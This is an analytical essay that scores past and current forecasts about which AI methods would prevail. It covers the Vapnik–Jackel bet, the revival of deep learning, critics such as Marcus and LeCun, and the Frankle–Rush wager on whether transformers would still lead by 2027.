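The success of backpropagation in 1986 revived interest in neural networks, but within ten years many researchers were losing it again. Hinton has said that he, Rumelhart and Williams had worked out the method in 1981 but dropped it after getting poor results on the one problem they tried. In 1985 he tried the same problem again and the method worked fairly well.

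The new rival was the support vector machine, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed at Bell Labs. In its basic form, it separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. If no straight boundary works, it in effect converts each example into a large set of fixed features, using a mathematical shortcut that avoids calculating them all. The training problem has a single best solution, so the same data and settings give the same result, whereas a neural network's result depends on its random starting weights. Vapnik also had a theory that put an upper limit on his machines' errors on new data, and neural networks had no theory as good.

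Larry Jackel, who ran the department at Bell Labs where both methods were under study, thought the theory would catch up. On 14 March 1995 he and Vapnik signed a wager with two propositions, each for a fancy dinner:

1. Jackel bet that by 14 March 2000 people would understand why big neural networks work well on large data sets, with clear conditions and mathematical limits. Vapnik bet that they would not. If Vapnik worked out the explanation himself, he would still win.
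2. Vapnik bet that by 14 March 2005 no one in his right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet that someone would.

LeCun, who worked in Jackel's department, signed as witness.

Jackel and Vapnik each lost the bet on his own prediction. Jackel lost the first because no satisfactory theory existed in 2000. Vapnik lost the second because banks were still reading cheques in 2005 with networks like those LeCun had built in the 1990s. In 2003, researchers at Microsoft had also used convolutional networks to set a record for recognising handwritten digits.

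Vapnik's bet was hard to win as worded, because a few sensible users were enough to make him lose. He would have won a bet that most machine learning researchers would prefer other methods in 2005.

Vapnik had good reason for confidence in 1995, when his general method read handwritten digits almost as accurately as networks designed for images. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995), which he co-wrote, reported an error rate of 0.9% for the best single convolutional network, 0.7% for a combination of several, and 1.1% for Vapnik's method. His method had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way.

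Hinton's later account of why deep networks had trained poorly helps explain why so many people predicted the wrong winner. In the 1990s the usual view was that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks, and this matched most experiments. Hinton thinks the causes were practical: computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets were hundreds of times too small, and researchers started training with weights that were too small. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal at each layer as it passes backwards through the network. If every layer reduces the signal to a quarter, only about a millionth remains after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

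He also describes support vector machines as perceptrons with a clever addition, since they learn one layer of weights on top of fixed features. This works well when the data have a fairly simple structure hidden by noise, as in many statistical problems. Pictures and speech have a complicated structure and relatively little noise, so a system that can learn its own features does better on them. Researchers who tested both methods on small, noisy data sets therefore had good reasons to prefer Vapnik's support vector machines.

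The second decline ended in 2012, when a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15%, compared with 26% for the best entry that used another method. The network still learned by backpropagation, but it trained on 1.2 million labelled images using two graphics processors.

### Two predictions from brain research

While neural networks were out of favour, Hawkins argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that neither they nor symbolic AI would produce real intelligence without a better theory of the neocortex. He did not expect hardware to be an obstacle for long. He estimated that the neocortex has 32 trillion synapses, and that storing them at two bits each would take 8 trillion bytes of memory, which would soon be affordable. He hoped that within ten years intelligent machines would be among the most active fields in science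 and technology.

The excitement had arrived by 2014, as Hawkins had predicted, but it came from deep learning rather than his own software. His book also listed predictions about neurons, for example that cells throughout the cortex should become more active in anticipation of an event. Those predictions are easier to test than a claim about an industry.

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain in ten years. He meant a computer simulation that modelled each neuron in detail. His Blue Brain Project in Lausanne had already simulated about 10,000 neurons of a rat's cortex. In 2013 the European Union made his plan the basis of the Human Brain Project, which was to receive about a billion euros over ten years.

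Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that the aim was premature and the project badly managed, and Markram soon lost control of it. In 2015 he and his colleagues published a simulation of 31,000 rat neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. The prediction was wrong, because no one had simulated a whole human brain in such detail by 2019, or even by the time the project ended in 2023. A faster computer would not have been enough, because nobody had measured most of the connections that such a simulation would have to copy.

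### What the failures have in common

Simon, Vapnik, Hawkins, Markram and the planners of the Fifth Generation all made ten-year forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues found that forecasts of human-level AI looked further ahead, to 15 to 25 years, perhaps because the ten-year forecasters were promoting particular methods. A large advance seems plausible within ten years, which is also soon enough to interest potential funders. Only Hawkins's hope came true on time, through a method he had dismissed.

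Critics were also too quick to conclude from practical failures that a method could not work in principle. Researchers dismissed neural networks in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, and both times the networks were too small and had too little data to show what they could do. But faster computers alone would not have been enough for the perceptron, which also needed hidden layers and a way to train them, or for Cyc, whose progress depended on people writing down facts. Researchers have to know what limits a method before they can conclude that it has no future or that it only needs more computation.

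Any such list also overstates how often forecasters fail, because people retell the spectacular mistakes. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, extended the trend in the number of components on a chip and predicted about 65,000 by 1975. The industry came close, and Armstrong and colleagues count the continuing trend as a highly successful forecasting model. Few people collect such modest forecasts about AI, or the methods that researchers abandoned and never revived. The return of neural networks shows that a discarded method can recover, but without a count of the methods that never did, no one can estimate from it how likely the next one is to recover.

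## Predictions that deep learning would be replaced, 2012 to 2026

After 2012 deep learning was the dominant method, and its critics began to predict its replacement. They are graded by the same rule as the earlier forecasters, but most have given no date, or one that has not arrived yet, so this period has fewer clear failures than the earlier one and many more claims that nobody can score.

### Marcus and the wall

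The psychologist Gary Marcus has criticised deep learning since its revival. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he listed ten concerns, including that networks need huge amounts of data, transfer poorly to new situations and cannot tell causes from correlations. He did not want researchers to abandon deep learning, but he concluded that it "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach general intelligence.

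This forecast has no date, and "supplemented" can mean many things. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 combined networks with symbolic programs, much as Marcus recommends, but general language models overtook them a year later. However, chatbots now often run small programs to do arithmetic, and Marcus could call that a supplement too. Only a generally intelligent system made of a network alone would clearly refute him.

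In March 2022 Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in the magazine *Nautilus*. He was wrong if he meant that progress would stop, as OpenAI's release of GPT-4 showed a year later, but he was closer to the truth if he meant that larger models would still be unreliable. In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still often state falsehoods fluently, and OpenAI admitted this when it released the model.

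Marcus has made one forecast that people will be able to score properly. In May 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that in 2029 AI would still fail at least three of five tasks:

- follow a film and explain what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
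- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Musk did not take the bet. Systems such as Harmonic's Aristotle have since made progress on the last task, while the kitchen task looks much further from being solved. But the bet allows any method, so a pass would count against Marcus's view of deep learning only if deep learning was responsible. Deep learning could also still be the best available method even if AI fails.

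### A pattern in 16,625 abstracts

In *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) looked for trends in the abstracts of AI papers posted to a large online archive between 1993 and November 2018. Words such as "logic" and "rule" became rarer, while "data" and "network" became more common. Mentions of neural networks rose from the early 2010s, and mentions of reinforcement learning rose a few years later. Drawing also on older history, Hao argued that a different technique had dominated each decade since the 1950s. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told her that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end.

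A prediction that something "might soon" happen is too vague to be proved wrong. The subheading may originally have made a stronger claim. In a blog's repost from the day MIT Technology Review published the article, the era is "coming to an end", but in a copy from 2022 it "may come to an end".

The pattern is easier to judge, because it implies that another technique should dominate the 2020s. Nearly seven years into the decade, no other technique does, so the forecast is failing with three years left. The evidence for the pattern was also weak. The abstracts cover less than half of the period, and Hao describes steady competition between methods in the 1990s and 2000s, which does not fit the claim that Bayesian networks and then support vector machines dominated. The knowledge-based systems of the 1980s were symbolic, like the leading methods of the 1970s, so those two decades could equally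 count as a single period of symbolic dominance.

In 2026 the same magazine listed the ten things that matter most in AI. According to TechTarget (2026), it said large language models would be followed by "LLMs+", meaning improved large language models.

### Hawkins's condition and LeCun's deadline

According to Byrnes's summary of a 2019 interview, *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, Hawkins thought the hard part of his theory was done, and that people should be able to build machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years if he could persuade AI researchers to adopt it. The forecast runs to 2039, but most AI researchers have not adopted his theory. If they never do, nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong, even if deep learning reaches human-level intelligence.

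LeCun has made several kinds of forecast, with differing success. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. This forecast failed, as chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023. His example was well known online by then, so one right answer is weak evidence, but the models could also handle variations on it.

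LeCun's broader claim is still open. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he said at Davos in January 2026 that nobody would reach human-level intelligence "by training LLMs or by training on text only". He argued that language is easy compared with the physical world, which is why AI can pass the bar exam but there are still no domestic robots. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. A claim that something will never happen can be disproved but never confirmed, and it is unclear what would disprove this one, because leading models already learn from images and reinforcement learning as well as text. If one of them reached human level, LeCun could say that it was no longer a language model in his sense.

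LeCun has set a deadline only once. At Davos in January 2025, he said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use the language models of the day, at least as the central component of an AI system. Vapnik used almost the same words in his losing bet of 1995, which LeCun witnessed. A few sensible users are enough to prove either prediction wrong, although LeCun's qualification about the central component gives him some protection. His forecast runs until January 2030. A year after making it, he complained to the audience at Davos that the AI industry was "completely LLM-pilled".

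LeCun also called world models "the next AI revolution", without saying when it would come. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and Sutton's Oak Lab are trying other methods, and it is not yet known whether either will succeed.

### The optimists' record

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. The five-year forecast failed in 2021. The ten-year forecast runs until November 2026 and is about to fail too, at least for the whole job. Networks can match specialists at some narrow tasks, such as spotting a particular condition on a chest X-ray. But Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of training places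 in diagnostic radiology, and that radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Unlike most of deep learning's critics, he had named a method, a task and a date.

The claim that larger-scale pre-training would be enough is harder to judge, because few people stated it plainly. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text or other data. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, came close in May 2022 when he wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" But his list of remaining work included smarter memory and innovative data as well as bigger models, so almost any later improvement would fit the list.

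By the end of 2024, some of the people most closely associated with scaling had changed their emphasis. In December, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pre-training as the field knew it would "unquestionably end" because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI had already released o1, which it trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

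In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, which relied mainly on more pre-training. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4.5 scored 37% on a 2024 mathematics contest for American school students, up from 9% for the earlier GPT-4o. o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason, scored 87%. More pre-training still helped, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped more on this kind of problem.

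Developers now routinely add reinforcement learning, so the strong claim, that pre-training alone would suffice, did not correctly predict what they would do. Pre-training was still useful. DeepSeek's R1-Zero raised its score on the same contest from 16% to 71% through reinforcement learning, but it started from a large pre-trained model. The weaker claim, that deep learning will reach general intelligence if developers supply enough computation in some form, is still open.

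Other optimistic forecasts can be checked soon. According to Kahn, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do "Nobel-level" research in several fields within two. He also said that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within five years. The forecast about developers has about three months left, and companies still employ many of them. Amodei could say he meant writing code and not the jobs, so whether he was right will depend on what counts as replacing someone's work.

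Hassabis gave a 50% chance of human-level general intelligence within the decade, though not through models built exactly like today's. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed. Neither outcome would prove a single 50% forecast right or wrong. His prediction about how the models would be built is too easy to satisfy, because developers never build two generations in exactly the same way.

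### The Frankle and Rush wager

The clearest test of whether one method will replace another is a bet about the transformer, made in 2022 by Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech. Frankle bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, and Rush bet against it. The quoted terms are from *Is attention all you need?*, a page on the prediction market Manifold.

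Rush explained his reasons for the bet in an interview with Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*. While preparing a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, he had concluded that their core structure had not changed in any important way. He was also interested in S4, a different design that was doing well on some tasks, and wanted to show faith in researchers with small budgets. But he already expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so developers avoid risky changes. Chip designers also build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes it harder for other designs to compete. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing.

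Rush's side of the bet depends on a weakness in transformers, which is that attention needs much more computation as texts get longer. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, all of which are lists of numbers. To process a token, the layer multiplies its query by the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1 (softmax), and takes the weighted average of the values. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 query-key multiplications, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. A text 100 times as long therefore needs 10,000 times as many.

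S4 is a state-space model, which replaces this growing list of comparisons with a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form, the memory h changes with each new input x according to

h_t = A h_{t−1} + B x_t,

and the layer reads its output from h_t. A, B and the rule for reading the memory are learned. The work for each token stays the same however long the text is, but the layer can no longer look up an earlier token exactly, because it has blended all of them into h.

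A third design, linear attention, makes the wager difficult to judge. It leaves out the softmax, so the output for token t is the sum of (q_t · k_i) v_i over all tokens i so far. The query is the same in every term, so the layer can take it outside the sum and keep a running table instead:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, with output S_t q_t.

This started as attention, but it now has a fixed-size memory and an update rule, like a state-space model. Whether it is "Transformer-like" depends on whether one considers its origin or how it works.

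Palazzolo, in *Could State Space Models Kill Large Language Models?*, suggested that transformers might soon fall out of favour. The title wrongly treats the two as separate, since a state-space model trained on text is itself a language model. The independent writer Gwern was more sceptical in mid-2023, finding that no variant had displaced standard transformers in more than a few niches. Pure alternatives have remained small. Mamba, the best-known successor to S4, and its rivals Hyena and RWKV have under 15 billion weights, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), and have shown only limited ability with long texts.

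Hybrids have done much better. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 model releases by how they handle context. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different mechanisms, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to 22 September. These figures overstate the move away from transformers, because they include models that only combine attention to nearby tokens with attention to the whole text. Developers have also changed their minds. MiniMax, a Chinese company, went from a hybrid with linear attention back to full attention, and later combined full attention with sparse attention, which uses only some of the earlier tokens.

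Tan and colleagues also list the designs of eleven of the strongest open models in September 2026. In five of them, including Kimi K3 and three Qwen models, about three-quarters of the layers use a fixed-size memory. The other six use some form of attention in every layer. All eleven can look up individual earlier tokens. The list does not show which design is better, since the models also differ in size and training.

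Two papers from 2026 give reasons to expect that some attention will remain. *Who Asks, Who Answers* found that in hybrid models the linear layers help determine what to look up, while the softmax layers retrieve it. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* analyses a task in which a model must apply several functions in sequence. On this task, even exponentially more linear layers than full-attention layers bring only a marginal gain. The proof covers one task and does not settle what works in practice, but it suggests that adding linear layers, which need less compute, cannot always make up for having fewer full-attention layers.

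Frankle is very likely to win unless the two men adopt a narrow definition of a transformer. A Manifold user who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported that they count as transformers if the experts do. No similar ruling seems to exist for hybrids. A separate Manifold market, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts a model as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing of information between tokens. Kimi K3 would probably pass that test, but would probably fail if only softmax attention counted. Rush told Potts that he and Frankle would also have to discuss diffusion models, which produce an output by gradually removing noise and often contain transformer layers.

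Rush wins only if these hybrids count as something else and lead on most language tasks. This could be hard to check, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the full designs of their models and the proposition does not list the tasks.

Forecasters have disagreed about the transformer's prospects. In 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland asked on Metaculus, a forecasting site, whether transformers would still lead on most tests of language processing. That October, 13 forecasters gave it a 72% chance, and by November 2025, 19 forecasters gave it 98%. The probability on Manifold, where people bet with play money, was only 64% in April 2026. Uncertainty about hybrids may explain part of the gap between the two sites, though both groups of forecasters are small.

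### What researchers expect

The best-known survey on whether current methods will be enough comes from a panel report by AAAI (2025), a scholarly society for AI researchers. In it, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents worked in universities, and just over half were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that another 19%, or about 90 people, worked in companies. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what the people building the largest models expect.

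News reports often narrowed the survey's question. The Decoder's headline is about language models, and TechSpot says the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. The survey asked about all current AI approaches, so the scepticism was broader than those reports suggest. That breadth also makes it harder to judge whether respondents were right. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was already in use when they answered, so some may have counted it as a current approach while others saw it as the kind of new idea that scaling would need. The question also had no deadline, which makes the answers harder still to judge.

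Researchers had expressed similar scepticism in an earlier survey. In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, Julian Michael and colleagues asked more than 300 language-processing researchers whether scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field this century. Only 17% agreed, far fewer than the 47% the respondents had predicted. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they cannot show whether opinion changed in between.

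Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that someone will find a new architecture that is as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network. Altman gave no date, and he was talking about a new kind of neural network, so he could be right without deep learning being replaced.

### What would count as a paradigm shift

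In his comparison, Altman treats the transformer as a great leap, and in language processing it was. When Uszkoreit introduced it on Google's research blog in *Transformer* (2017), recurrent networks were at the core of the leading systems for translation and question answering. Transformers replaced them within a few years. But both were trained with gradient descent, so whether this was a paradigm shift depends on which part of the method has to change for a shift to count as one.

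The training of reasoning models is a similar case. In a simple version, a model attempts the same mathematical problem eight times, writing out its steps, and a program checks the final answers. Suppose two attempts are right. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then adjusts the weights to make the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the six failures less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The model now learns from its own attempts instead of human text, which is a large change. But the network is still the same, and gradient descent still adjusts its weights.

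| Change | Learning rule | Architecture | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers replace recurrent networks, from 2017 | Same | New | Same |
| Pre-training on large amounts of text, from 2018 | Same | Same | Raw text, where many earlier systems used labelled examples |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning, from 2024 | Same | Same | Its own attempts, after pre-training |
| Hybrids with fixed-size memories, mostly from 2024 | Same | Partly new | Same |

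If a paradigm shift requires a new learning rule, none has occurred since 2012, so Domingos's forecast is failing and those who expected deep learning to keep improving with scale have predicted well. If a new architecture or a new source of training is enough, several shifts have occurred. Domingos then looks right about the 2020s because the transformer now dominates, but the strong claim for pre-training fails because developers needed something new.

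A fair score of these predictions has to apply one definition to both sides, but critics and optimists are each tempted to switch between the two. A critic may call reinforcement learning a new paradigm to show that scaling fell short, then require a new learning rule before admitting that deep learning has adapted. An optimist may defend scaling by calling reinforcement learning more of the same, then call it a revolution when describing the progress.

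The learning rule matters most in the dispute between brain-inspired AI and deep learning. Hawkins expects machines that learn in a different way, which a better arrangement of layers would not provide. By this standard, the transformer was a paradigm shift within language processing but not in AI as a whole. Developers added reinforcement learning for reasoning to pre-training, so it was not a replacement.
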